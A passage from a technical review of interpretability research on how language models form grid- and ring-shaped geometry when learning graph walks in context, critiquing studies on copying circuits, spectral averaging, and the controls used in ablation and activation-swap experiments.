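**Shuffled walks.** The simplest control shuffles the words in the prompt, which preserves each word's frequency and meaning but removes the links between words. If a grid still appeared, it would have to come from word frequency, word meaning or the analysis itself. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a control for ordinary prose, but not for its graph walks.

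The experimenter should also change which word sits on which node. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) drew a new assignment for each of 200 trials, although it measured only accuracy on this task. jackransome's informal replication on Llama-3.1-8B, reported in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, moved the same words to new places on the grid. The two leading directions in activation space then had little in common with the earlier ones, whereas repeats with the original placement gave similar directions. The plane in which the grid appears therefore depends on the placement rather than being a ready-made map, so averaging principal components across trials is risky.

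**Equal-degree graphs.** On the 4-by-4 grid, a word's frequency and number of neighbours both depend on its position. The two 25-node graphs from the training protocol, a wrap-around grid and a ring with links to second neighbours, would remove both differences. Every word has four neighbours in either graph, so a model that guessed evenly among the 25 words would be 16% accurate on both. The analysis must keep at least four components, because the wrap-around grid should form two circles and a two-dimensional plot could show only part of the pattern.

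*文脈内構造切替下での大規模言語モデルにおける文脈内表現学習の幾何学的解析* (堀場 and 矢向, 2026), a Japanese conference paper without peer review, is about the geometry of in-context learning when the structure changes. Horiba and Yakoh gave Llama 3.2 1B prompts of 3,000 tokens in which the graph changed after 1,000 tokens and changed back after 2,000. When both graphs used the same words but shared no links, the model's predictions switched to the new graph and later returned fairly quickly to the old one. The energy, however, fell to similar low values for both graphs.

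They take this as a sign that the model holds both structures at once. But they divided the energy by the number of links and dimensions, not by the spread of the vectors, so it could have fallen for both graphs just because all the words' vectors moved closer together.

Dividing by the spread would reveal this, because two graphs without shared links usually cannot both have very low energy. For the calendar ring and the step-five ring, the two normalised energies of any arrangement of the months add up to at least 2. Waves that repeat every six months reach this minimum, with an energy of 1 on each ring, but they place January and July at the same point.

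In another condition, the second graph had its own words, and the energy of the first graph stayed low after the switch. This is weak evidence of memory, because the old words no longer occurred and, in a model like Llama, later text cannot change the activations at earlier positions. The shared-word condition is therefore more informative.

A model could predict valid neighbours by copying words that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. To test for this, Park and colleagues compared Llama's accuracy with the chance that a given word has already occurred. After l random draws from n words, this chance is 1 − [(n − 1)/n]ˡ. For 25 words, it is 87% after 50 draws and 98% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, matching neither this formula nor a version that required two occurrences. This rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two examples,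 but not one whose copying becomes more reliable with repetition.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-27B does more than copy word pairs from its prompt. They built a 4-by-4 grid in which each node was a group of four words. The prompt followed a walk between neighbouring groups, with one word drawn at random from the current group at each step. Two neighbouring groups allow sixteen word pairs in each direction, so the researchers could leave out some pairs and still show that the groups were linked. For these unseen pairs, the model separated valid from invalid next words better after a long prompt than after a short one, by 2.2 standard deviations.

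Copying exact pairs cannot explain that result. But the four words in each group had related meanings, such as animals or foods, so the model might have learned that foods tend to follow animals. Grouping the words at random would rule out this explanation. The study measured how straight the path of activations was from one token to the next, so it also does not show whether the words took on the grid's modes.

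In a graph with one word per node, leaving out a link changes the data graph. A ring of ten words with one link missing is a line, and its slowest mode puts the two end words furthest apart. The spectral account therefore predicts that the circle will open into an arc. If the model closed the gap and gave the unseen neighbour a high probability, it would be using something other than the prompt's pair counts, such as a tendency from training to complete familiar patterns.

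## Finding what produces the geometry in the prompt experiment

Park and colleagues interpreted the grid in Llama's activations as a reorganisation that lets the model predict valid neighbours. In a 2026 post for ICLR Blogposts, Arditi proposes a simpler explanation, that the model solves the task by copying and the grid in the plots is a by-product of the copying.

### Copying what came next last time

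Arditi's proposed mechanism is an induction circuit, which needs two kinds of attention head. Suppose the prompt contains "apple bird" and later "apple" again. A previous-token head has already copied information about "apple" into the position of "bird". At the second "apple", an induction head attends to positions that carry this information, including that of "bird", and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. The walk moves only along links, so any word that followed "apple" earlier is a neighbour of "apple" and a valid next word.

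To find these heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 32 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Arditi scored all 1,024 heads on how much attention each gave to the preceding token, and how much to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Arditi then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero while the model processed 1,400-word walks on the 4-by-4 grid. Accuracy is again the total probability the model assigns to valid next words. Guessing evenly among the sixteen words would score about 0.20.

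| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Broken up |

The fourth row agrees with the finding of Lepori and colleagues that good geometry doesn't guarantee good predictions. It doesn't show that the grid is useless. For that, one would want a model that loses the grid and keeps its accuracy, and removing the previous-token heads damaged both. This is what one would expect whether or not the grid matters, because induction heads depend on what the previous-token heads write. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the same dependence in three other models. In Pythia 1B, for instance, removing eight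 previous-token heads cut the score on an artificial copying test from 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads left it at 4.40%. (The baselines are very low, and in one of the three models the random heads also cost most of the score.)

Arditi judged the geometry from PCA plots, without measuring energies or principal angles, so a grid that is still visible in the plots could have become much weaker.

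### One round of averaging

Previous-token heads can produce a grid because the preceding word on a walk is always a neighbour of the current word. A head that adds information about the preceding word to the current word's vector mixes in one neighbour, and averaging over many occurrences of the current word mixes in all of them. Arditi reduced this to a toy model. Each of the sixteen grid words gets a random vector of 4,096 numbers, and one step adds to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA shows a shapeless cloud before the step and a clear grid after it.

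The calculation works as it did for local averaging on the ring of months. On a ring of ten words, a wave with k cycles has a gain of 1 + cos(2πk/10), and its variance is multiplied by the square of the gain. High-dimensional random vectors start with almost equal variance in all nine non-constant modes.

| Cycles (k) | Number of modes | Squared gain | Share of variance before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
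| 1 | 2 | 3.27 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.71 | 22% | 31% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.48 | 22% | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

A two-dimensional plot of the averaged vectors shows the ring, because the slowest pair of waves now accounts for about 60% of the variance. A mode with Laplacian eigenvalue μ on this ring has a gain of 2 − μ/2. Averaging is therefore a spectral filter that scales each mode of the graph according to its eigenvalue, without computing any eigenvectors.

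So the by-product reading is compatible with a spectral cause. If Arditi is right, the model does not rearrange its vectors in order to trace the graph, but the transitions in the prompt still determine the arrangement through the graph's modes. The mixing itself may be more than a by-product. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on Markov chains (sequences in which each state depends only on the one before). It finds that the first attention layer writes the current and previous states into one vector, which the second layer can use to estimate what usually comes next. The mixing is then a working part of the circuit, whether or not any later step uses the overall layout.

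The filter favours slow waves only if each word keeps enough of its own vector. If a word's new vector were just the average of its neighbours' vectors, the gain would be cos(2πk/10), and the alternating pattern would become the largest single component, with 25% of the variance. Linked words would then be far apart. Transformers avoid this because their residual connections carry each token's own vector forward.

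The toy ring also has less global structure than it appears to. After one round, a word's expected inner product is 1.5 with itself, 1 with a neighbour, 0.25 with a word two links away and 0 with any word further away. Words three links apart are therefore as distant as words five links apart, and the ring looks complete only in the projection onto two components. One could check whether Llama's geometry has the same limit by comparing only pairs at least three links apart. Lepori and colleagues correlated distances between activations with distances in the graph and generally found that the correlation rose with prompt length, but they pooled near and distant pairs.

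### Averaging at every layer

Yang and colleagues study the effect of repeating this averaging through a deep network. They assume that each layer divides its attention among four targets: occurrences of the current word, occurrences of its neighbours, all words, and the first token of the prompt, which often receives surplus attention in transformers. More frequent neighbours receive more attention. Let ρ_A be the share that goes to the word itself and ρ_B the share that goes to its neighbours. The other two shares add the same vector to every word, which does not affect the arrangement.

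Let W be the adjacency matrix with each link multiplied by the frequencies of the two words it joins, and let D hold the row sums of W. In suitably scaled coordinates, a layer of attention then multiplies the table of word vectors by

ρ_A I + ρ_B D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

On a ring, this multiplies the wave with k cycles by ρ_A + ρ_B cos(2πk/n), where n is the number of words. Arditi's toy model is the one-layer case with equal shares, up to an overall factor.

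According to the theorem, all occurrences of a word within a layer approach a single vector as the prompt grows, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the position. The size of the faster modes relative to the slower ones also tends to zero as the number of layers grows. The feed-forward parts of the network can do almost anything to individual vectors, provided they don't amplify the faster modes by more than the attention suppresses them.

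Even weak mixing can have a large effect over many layers. Suppose each of 26 layers gives a tenth of its attention to the current word and a tenth to its neighbours, and the residual connection adds the old vector unchanged. On the ring of ten words, the slowest pair's gain in each layer is only about 4% higher than the next pair's. If the vectors start out random, the slowest pair has 90% of the variance after all 26 layers.

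To check that the assumed attention pattern is realistic, Yang and colleagues measured attention in a real model and found over 72% of the weight on the current word, its neighbours or the first token. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes the first token, and because on the 4-by-4 grid, attention spread evenly over the whole walk would already put 28% of its weight on the current word and its neighbours.

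They also made 1% of the steps in the walk jump to a random word. With a long enough prompt, Llama stopped predicting such jumps. This agrees with the theory, but a circuit that copies the most frequent successor would leave out rare jumps too.

In the weekday experiment, the usual order of the days stayed dominant, which suggests that real networks are far from the theorem's limit. The theory predicts that original meanings fade when they vary quickly along the new graph, so either the mixing in Llama is weak compared with the geometry it starts from, or other parts of the network keep restoring the usual order.

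### Why the grid appears late

Arditi points out a problem with the by-product interpretation. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so the grid should appear early, but it becomes clear only after many hundreds of words.

Uneven sampling of neighbours doesn't solve this. Arditi averaged each word's vectors over the last 200 positions, which contain each word about 12 times regardless of prompt length. If each vector held only the current word and the one before it, the averages would be about as grid-like after 300 words as after 1,400.

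The theory of Yang and colleagues predicts gradual improvement because each position draws on neighbours from the whole prompt. But attention that finds a word's neighbours anywhere in the prompt resembles what induction heads do, and the grid survived when Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads. A previous-token head doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since it puts all its attention on one neighbour instead of dividing it among them. The theorem also predicts that differences due to the preceding word gradually disappear, but in Arditi's plot of single activations, vectors for "math" late in the walk still formed separate clusters depending on whether "plane" or "egg" came before.

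A combination of heads could explain all three observations. Previous-token heads would first add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. Heads in later layers that attend to earlier occurrences of the same word would then collect this information from the whole prompt. The grid would therefore depend on previous-token heads but not on induction heads, and it would sharpen as the prompt gets longer, since a word has occurred about 12 times after 200 steps and about 88 times after 1,400. This is a conjecture, but Arditi's method could test it. If it is right, removing the heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the same word should leave a faint grid that no longer sharpens with prompt length.

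### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) built prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 100-token segments. Each segment was a walk on one of two competing graphs, the 4-by-4 grid or a ring of sixteen words. They argue from behavioural, geometric and intervention evidence that copying can't fully explain the results.

The behavioural evidence is that the model needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted a model in which the starting bias against a graph grows with the length of its edge list, 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring, and found a positive penalty. A circuit that copies more reliably after more repetitions would also learn the ring sooner, although they say copying heads would show no such penalty, because a walk takes each directed step once every 32 tokens on average on the ring and once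 every 48 on the grid. The grid also took longer to learn as the share of ring segments rose, but a copier would show the same delay because the prompt then contains fewer grid steps.

The geometric evidence comes from prompts where both graphs use the same sixteen words in equal shares. PCA plots showed the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular planes. Kowalyshyn and colleagues expected copying to give a single blend of the two, which sounds reasonable but isn't generally true. Take sixteen words on an ordinary ring and on a second ring that links words three places apart, and let the average cover neighbours on both rings equally. One round of Arditi's averaging then multiplies the wave with k cycles by

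1 + ½cos(2πk/16) + ½cos(2π × 3k/16)

The waves with one cycle have the largest gain, 1.65, and form the ordinary ring. The waves with five cycles have the next largest, 1.27, and form the second ring. These two pairs of waves account for 34% and 20% of the variance, compared with 13% for each pair in random vectors, and they lie in perpendicular planes. A single blended table of neighbours can therefore produce two separate global structures.

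Their energy figures don't support the case. The normalised energy rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, although better alignment should lower it. Random vectors on a sixteen-word ring would average 1.07 by this measure and a perfect circle would score 0.08, so the model's vectors were much closer to random than to the circle the plots seem to show.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended on the same word. While the model processed the ring prompt, they replaced its activation at the last word with the one from the grid prompt, one layer at a time. They then measured how far the model's predictions shifted from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete switch. Across 200 pairs, the average was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. In the later layers, the swap shifted predictions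 even towards grid neighbours whose link to the last word had never appeared in the ring prompt.

They take this result as evidence that the model is not merely replaying word pairs. But the inserted activation came from the grid prompt, where a 1,400-token walk takes each step of the grid about 29 times. An induction head could already have written the answer into that activation, particularly in the last few layers. A fair test would also leave the link out of the grid prompt.

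Steering is a more interesting test because it uses one vector for all prompts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts. Adding five times this difference to the activations for new ring prompts moved the preference by 0.45, compared with 0.02 for a random vector of the same length and −0.01 for a vector computed after shuffling the graph labels. This is good evidence that a shared direction affects the predictions, but that direction may not encode the layout of the grid. Grid walks favour the central words and ring walks don't, so the vector could work partly by promoting words that are common in grid walks and are therefore common neighbours there.

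They conclude that both mechanisms operate together. They acknowledge that links missing from the ring prompt responded late to swaps and hardly at all to steering, which favors the copying account. Their evidence that copying is not the complete explanation seems weaker than they suggest, since a copying circuit could account for most of it.

### Removing directions and heads together

Besides moving words around the grid, jackransome removed part of the geometry itself. The post, which other papers cite under the name Ransome, combined the two leading components from ten walks with the same word placement and found three directions that held 93.3% of their variation. Accuracy on new walks fell as follows:

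| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| The three grid directions | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copying heads | 28% |
| Both the grid directions and the 32 heads | 20% |

Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute, though not all of it. That gives something to each side. The grid directions matter for the predictions, so the geometry is not a pure by-product, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without them and loses most of it without the heads. (The post misreports Arditi on one point, saying that the geometry disappeared when Arditi removed the induction heads.)

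Ransome compares the last row with a chance level of 18.8%, the average share of words that are valid next words. But a walk visits well-connected words more often, so guessing uniformly at random would score 19.8%. With both the 32 heads and the grid directions removed, the model did no better than that. The grid directions therefore carried nearly all the ability that remained after the heads were removed, which suggests that other heads also write to them.

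The random directions are a weak control. If variance were spread evenly, three of the 4,096 directions would hold about 0.07% of it, so removing them should do almost nothing. Arditi's account also predicts some of the damage. If the grid arises because vectors contain their predecessors, the grid directions contain information about predecessors, which induction heads need to find the right word to copy. The drop to 69.5% is therefore compatible with a model that copies word pairs and never uses the distances on the grid.

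### Tests that would separate the accounts

In all these experiments, the words before and after a given word come from the same set of neighbours. A one-way graph would make the two sets different. For example, each of sixteen words could have a different ordered pair of numbers from 1 to 4, and be followed only by words whose first number equals its second. The word (2, 3) could then lead to (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3) or (3, 4), and could follow only words whose second number is 2. All sixteen words would be equally frequent in a long walk. Words with the same first number would have the same predecessors, and words with the same second number would have the same successors.

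| Source of the geometry | Leading components of the word averages |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads mix in the preceding word | Mainly the first number (72% against 28% after one round) |
| Pair counts that ignore order, as M* does | Neither number favoured |
| The model arranges words by what can follow them | Mainly the second number |

The information that induction heads write about successors would also group the words by the second number. Repeating the measurement without those heads would show whether they are responsible. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a copying baseline. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* marks the point at which a model could copy a successor it has already seen, but notes that this is not an upper limit on what the model could learn about the graph.

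Another approach is to use a task that a model can't solve by copying from the last word. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models prompts of 20,000 letters from processes whose hidden states usually can't be identified from the last letter. A linear formula applied to the activations recovered an ideal predictor's estimate of the state, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each process and model (1 is a perfect fit). Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters, which a circuit matching only the current letter could not do.

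Balcells and colleagues also ran controls worth copying. They fed the models sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before. The formula still worked surprisingly well on these, but for most processes it worked better on the real sequences, so the activations contained more than pairwise information. When they inserted a different estimate in the last third of the layers, the predictions moved to match it, but a random estimate did not have this effect. They leave open whether the estimate affects predictions beyond the next letter, and a circuit that matches several letters at once could still explain the behaviour.

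For word graphs, the walker with momentum from the training experiments could serve the same purpose if it sometimes stayed on a word for several steps. Without these pauses, the preceding word on a ring reveals the direction of travel, so previous-token mixing alone would split each word's activations by direction. During a pause, the preceding word is the same as the current one and no longer reveals the direction. Activations that still split by direction would then have to contain information from further back. Swapping that part of the activations between prompts would show whether the model uses it to predict where the walker goes next.

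## Removing and swapping the predicted directions

An experimenter can also change the activation vectors while leaving the training text and the prompt alone. They can remove the part of each vector that follows a graph mode, or replace one word's coordinates with another's. If the model's answers change in the predicted way, the model uses the geometry, but this result gives no evidence about where the geometry came from.

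### From a mode to a direction

A mode has one value per word, but a direction in activation space has one value per activation coordinate. To convert one into the other, let H be the table of average activation vectors, with one row per word and the mean over words subtracted, and let φ be a mode of length one. The predicted direction is

w = Hᵀφ ÷ ‖Hᵀφ‖

This multiplies each word's vector by the mode's value at that word and sums the results. For the once-a-year cosine mode, January's vector has the largest positive weight, July's has the largest negative weight, and those of April and October have zero weight. The direction therefore points from the summer side of the circle to the winter side. If the representations follow the mode exactly, w is one of their principal axes. The squared length of Hᵀφ equals φᵀGφ, the measure of a mode's strength in the training experiments.

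Modes are at right angles to one another as patterns over words, but their directions in activation space may not be. To remove several at once, the experimenter finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace and puts them in the columns of a matrix Q. With h for an activation vector and μ for the average over words, removal is

h → h − QQᵀ(h − μ)

This moves every word to the average position within the subspace and changes nothing outside it. Subtracting QQᵀh instead would also shift all the words together, and that shift could affect the output for reasons unrelated to the geometry. To swap in the coordinates of word j, with average vector h̄ⱼ, the experimenter uses

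h → h + QQᵀ(h̄ⱼ − h)

The directions should come from different prompts than the ones used for testing. If the prompt supplies the graph, both sets of prompts need to put the same words on the same nodes, because the plane of the grid changes with the placement.

### Moving a word to another node

Park and colleagues ran a swap of this kind on their ring, grid and hexagonal lattice. For each of 1,000 random contexts, they took the activation at the last word and replaced its leading principal-component coordinates with those of another word, the target, averaged over the target's occurrences in the last 200 positions. They did this with every other word in the graph as the target. If later layers use these coordinates to locate the walk, the model should predict neighbours of the target word. The table gives the share of cases in which the top prediction was such a neighbour.

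| Graph | Two components | Three components | No intervention | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 61% | 77% | 20% | 17% |
| Grid | 57% | 68% | 17% | 16% |
| Hexagonal lattice | 30% | 42% | 7% | 6% |

The baseline is above zero because a neighbour of the current word can also be a neighbour of the target. With two components, at least one of the top three predictions was a valid neighbour in 91% of cases on the ring and 95% on the grid. For the hexagonal lattice, the paper gives 32% for this measure and 69% for the total probability on valid neighbours, but these figures cannot both be right. A word there has at most three neighbours, so when none of them is in the top three, their combined probability is at most half. The average could therefore be at most 66%. The two figures were probably swapped.

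Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary. They conclude that the components have some causal effect on the predictions but do not fully explain them, and that other vectors probably carry more information, for example about a word's neighbours. The effect of the third component supports this conclusion. Two components already determine a word's position on the ring, but adding a third raised the success rate by 16 points, so later layers must be using something besides that position.

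The swap also doesn't show that the model works out neighbours from distances on the map. If an induction head recognises words partly by their coordinates in the plane, a swapped word will lead it to the target's earlier occurrences, and the model will predict the target's neighbours just by copying what came next there.

The random vector is a weak control, as in Ransome's removal test, because a random direction accounts for almost none of the differences between words. Park and colleagues' description of the swap also does not give the vector's length or the layer where they intervened.

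### Good geometry that models fail to use

The swap tests only the word that immediately follows the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the same geometry a little later, and found that they mostly struggle to. The researchers call a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response there, even if a researcher can decode it. They tested Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, on lines and square grids of 16 or 25 words, with 1,000 assignments of words to positions in each condition.

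In their first task, they compared a walk in the model's own reply with a walk in the user's message. The model made reliable predictions only when the walk was in its own reply. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 words did not help. In their second task, adaptive world modelling, the walk was followed by examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two rows below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word.

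On the 4-by-4 grid, the models reached about 40% accuracy on both the one-step and two-step rules. Picking a random neighbour seen in the walk would score 33% on the one-step rule. The two-step rule has only eight valid cases on this grid, and the prompt showed six of them, which used twelve of the sixteen words. The question used another, and guessing among the remaining three would also score 33%. So 40% is weak evidence that the models used the grid at all.

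The models could learn the rule itself, since some scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words followed the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. This complicates describing the geometry as inert, because part of the problem may be that it is no longer there when the model has to use it.

Four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on lines: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids, but with explicit coordinates the two Gemini models made almost no errors. All four models date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The researchers had no access to the four models' activations, so the results concern only behaviour.

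Both studies could be right about the same model. Park and colleagues changed a word's coordinates and measured the effect on the next prediction, whereas Lepori and colleagues put other text between the walk and the answer. A model could use the coordinates for its next prediction but fail to use them after intervening text. Lepori and colleagues removed no directions, so a direct test would be to swap the coordinates of the walk's last word in both versions of their first task. If the swap changed the next word when the walk was in the model's own reply but not when it was in the user's message, the model would be using the geometry only in the first case.

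### Replacing a few directions at a time

A more informative test varies the number of directions and compares them with other directions in the same network. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* for transformers that learn from artificial datasets to make predictions about new ones. Such a network reads a set of input–output pairs and predicts the output at further inputs without changing its weights. "Spectral" here refers to the frequency of the signal in those pairs, not to the eigenvectors of a data graph, but the method would also apply to graph modes.

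They gave a network sine waves of different frequencies, applied PCA to its activations, and ranked the components by how strongly each correlated with frequency. They then took two signals, A and B, and replaced some of A's components with B's. The causal effect is

1 − (squared distance from the patched prediction to B's prediction) ÷ (squared distance from A's prediction to B's)

A score of 1 means that the network now predicts as if it had read B. One of the networks that they trained, with 128 dimensions, gave these results:

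| Components replaced | Most correlated with frequency | Random directions | Least correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.676 | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| 16 | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.115 |
| 32 | 0.977 | 0.326 | 0.135 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

They also tested the method on two cases where they already knew the answer. Before the first layer, the activations depend only on the input positions, which A and B share, and replacing them had no effect. Replacing the encoded output values, which contain the whole difference between the signals, scored 0.999.

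Another network was trained only on step-shaped functions, not waves. Replacing the 16 of its 192 components most related to frequency scored 0.68, compared with 0.06 for random directions and 0.01 for the least related components. The gap between the top components and random directions was zero for the first 100 training steps and rose steeply between steps 250 and 1,000, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

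The random controls match the number of directions replaced but not their variance. In the table, each random score is close to the share of dimensions replaced. For example, replacing 8 of 128 directions (6.3%) gave a score of 0.066. One would expect random directions to hold the same share of the variance, but a principal component can hold far more. In TabPFN 2.5, a widely used network of this type, the first component accounted for 74% of the variance in a test with smooth random functions. Replacing that component would change the predictions a lot, whatever information it carried.

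The same problem affects Sharma and colleagues' tests on real datasets, where they chose directions in TabPFN by variance alone. The top 64 of 192 directions transferred 85% to 95% of the achievable effect for all but one pair of datasets, while 64 random directions transferred 6% to 35%. They interpret this as locating the channel through which the context acts, not as evidence about frequency. A control supports this narrower reading, since the top directions still transferred 93% after they shuffled the second dataset's outputs to remove any relation to its inputs.

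### Damage in the right place

Another kind of control tests whether an intervention damages only the predictions that need the geometry. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, even though its tokens vary in length. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six components hold 95% of their variance.

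Removing the leading components at one early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not cause this damage. General disruption of the network should also have raised the error for ordinary words, so the contrast between tokens is a better control than the random subspace.

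They also ran a swap on a prompt with lines of 50 characters, in which the last line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum". The word and its full stop need ten characters, so the model should break the line. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count, within the six components, at three early layers and the last two tokens. This changed whether the model broke the line. The prediction is numerical, since the word should fit only at counts up to 40.

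A single direction in activation space predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't prove that the count occupies only that direction. Removing it alone would leave most of the curve in place. Removing one direction could also leave most of a graph geometry in place if that geometry is made up of several modes.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found by PCA may also carry unrelated features, because networks pack more features into their activations than they have dimensions. They consider this less likely for the character count, because the model represents it at almost every token. The concern is more serious for months or graph nodes, which occur in only a small share of text.

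*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows the same kind of subspace through the training of a small transformer. Early in training, removing the character-count subspace had no effect. As the curve took shape, the same removal increasingly impaired the prediction of line breaks. Running this test on checkpoints of a model that learns a graph could show whether the model starts to use the modes when they form or only later.

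### Keeping the eigenvalues and replacing the eigenvectors

A spectral method may work because of the eigenvalues rather than the particular eigenvectors. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (2026), Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tested this for the transfer of concepts between languages. They mapped a concept direction in one language, such as the difference between male and female words, to the corresponding direction in another. Before aligning the two languages, they rescaled the space so that the variance was equal along every eigenvector of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix.

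For the control, Acharya and colleagues kept the eigenvalues of that matrix and replaced its eigenvectors with random perpendicular directions. They compared both versions with plain alignment for 17 models and four language pairs, 68 combinations in all. The real eigenvectors beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, and the random ones did so in 51.0%. The two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.95). They conclude that any benefit of the method came from damping high-variance directions, whatever those directions represent.

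Both versions improved on plain alignment by an average of only about 0.001 in cosine similarity, so the test had little chance of revealing a special role for the real eigenvectors. It also scored the mapped vectors by their similarity to the true ones, not by their effect on a model's output, and it took the eigenvectors from the model's output vocabulary rather than from a data graph. The result is therefore evidence against this use of eigenvectors in translation, but not against the use of graph modes inside a network.

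As a control, an experimenter who removes a predicted plane should compare the effect with that of removing a plane of the same variance in another direction. If both removals cause the same damage, the variance is enough to explain the result.

### How removal can mislead

If the word vectors vary a lot along a direction, removing it changes them a lot, and later layers may fail simply because of the size of that change. The direction may also carry something else that the model needs. Acharya and colleagues split concept directions into a part along the top tenth of the eigenvectors and a part along the bottom tenth, and added each part to the activations while each model read Wikipedia passages. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 383% and 223%.

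They found this asymmetry in three of five models. It was absent or reversed in Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, and they chose which strength to report for each model after seeing all the results. Grammar is a partial explanation, since in six of eight models a classifier identified parts of speech more accurately from the high-variance directions than from the low-variance ones. They tested for the asymmetry by adding vectors instead of removing them, and "variance" again refers to the output vocabulary, so the result supports the concern about removal only indirectly.

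Equal eigenvalues cause a different problem. The two waves of a month circle share an eigenvalue, so the first principal component can point to January in one sample and to March in another. Removing one component flattens the circle into a line, and the choice of component determines which months coincide. For example, if the remaining axis runs from April to October, January and July land on the same point. An experimenter who removed "the first component" in several prompts would therefore average over different errors and might see no pattern. Removing both waves together avoids this problem.

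Later layers may also restore what the experimenter removed. Suppose the experimenter removes the grid from the last word of a walk at layer 12. Attention heads in layer 13 can still read grid coordinates from earlier occurrences of the same word and write them back. The predictions would then stay intact, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the grid. To check for this, the experimenter should measure the strength of the removed modes again in later layers. If they have returned, the removal has to cover all later layers, and perhaps earlier positions as well. Removing the modes in more places also disturbs more of the computation, so the controls must cover the same layers and positions.

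Removal can also create activations that never occur in normal use, such as all twelve months at the centre of their circle, and these may affect later layers in arbitrary ways. Many models rescale each vector to a standard length before the next computation. If the removed plane held 20% of a vector's squared length, this rescaling would make the rest of the vector 12% larger than it would be without the removal. A swap keeps the word on the circle, but it still creates an unnatural mixture, such as January's other features with July's coordinates. A swap can move a vector further than removal does. On a circle of radius 1, removal moves each month by 1, while a swap moves it by 0.52 if the other month is the next one and by 2 if it is the opposite one.

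A badly chosen direction can make it seem that the model uses a representation when it doesn't. For example, one activation coordinate might record the node without any later layer using it, while a second coordinate strongly affects the output but never varies in practice. If word A is at (0, 0) and word B is at (1, 0), replacing A's component along the diagonal direction with B's moves A to (½, ½). The output changes because the second coordinate has changed, even though the model doesn't use the first. Sharma and colleagues chose their directions on real data without labels to guard against such illusions.

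The formula w = Hᵀφ avoids this error, provided the experimenter defines what varies using word vectors from the same prompts. The direction is a weighted sum of differences between real words, so it cannot include a coordinate that is the same for all of them. A program that searches for the direction with the largest change in output can still make this error.

### A protocol with two equal circles

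The 5-by-5 grid that wraps around in both directions has a built-in variance-matched control. Its four slowest modes form two circles, one encoding a word's column and the other its row. The two circles have the same eigenvalue, and a random walk on the grid is symmetric between rows and columns, so the two planes should have about the same variance, but removing one should cause different errors from removing the other.

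The experimenter randomly assigns 25 unrelated words to the nodes and generates many walks. The experimenter uses half of the walks to compute the column and row directions from their modes, at a layer chosen in advance, and the other half for testing. PCA alone is not enough because the two circles share an eigenvalue, so it can return any mixture of them. Before removing anything, the experimenter checks that the planes have similar variance and are close to perpendicular. If they overlap, removing the column plane will also remove some of the row information.

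The predicted errors follow from the walk, in which half of all steps stay in the same row and half move one row up or down. A predictor that retains the row information but has lost the column information should therefore spread its predictions evenly over the five columns and assign no probability to words two rows away. It would put 30% of its probability on valid neighbours, compared with 16% for a uniform distribution over all 25 words.

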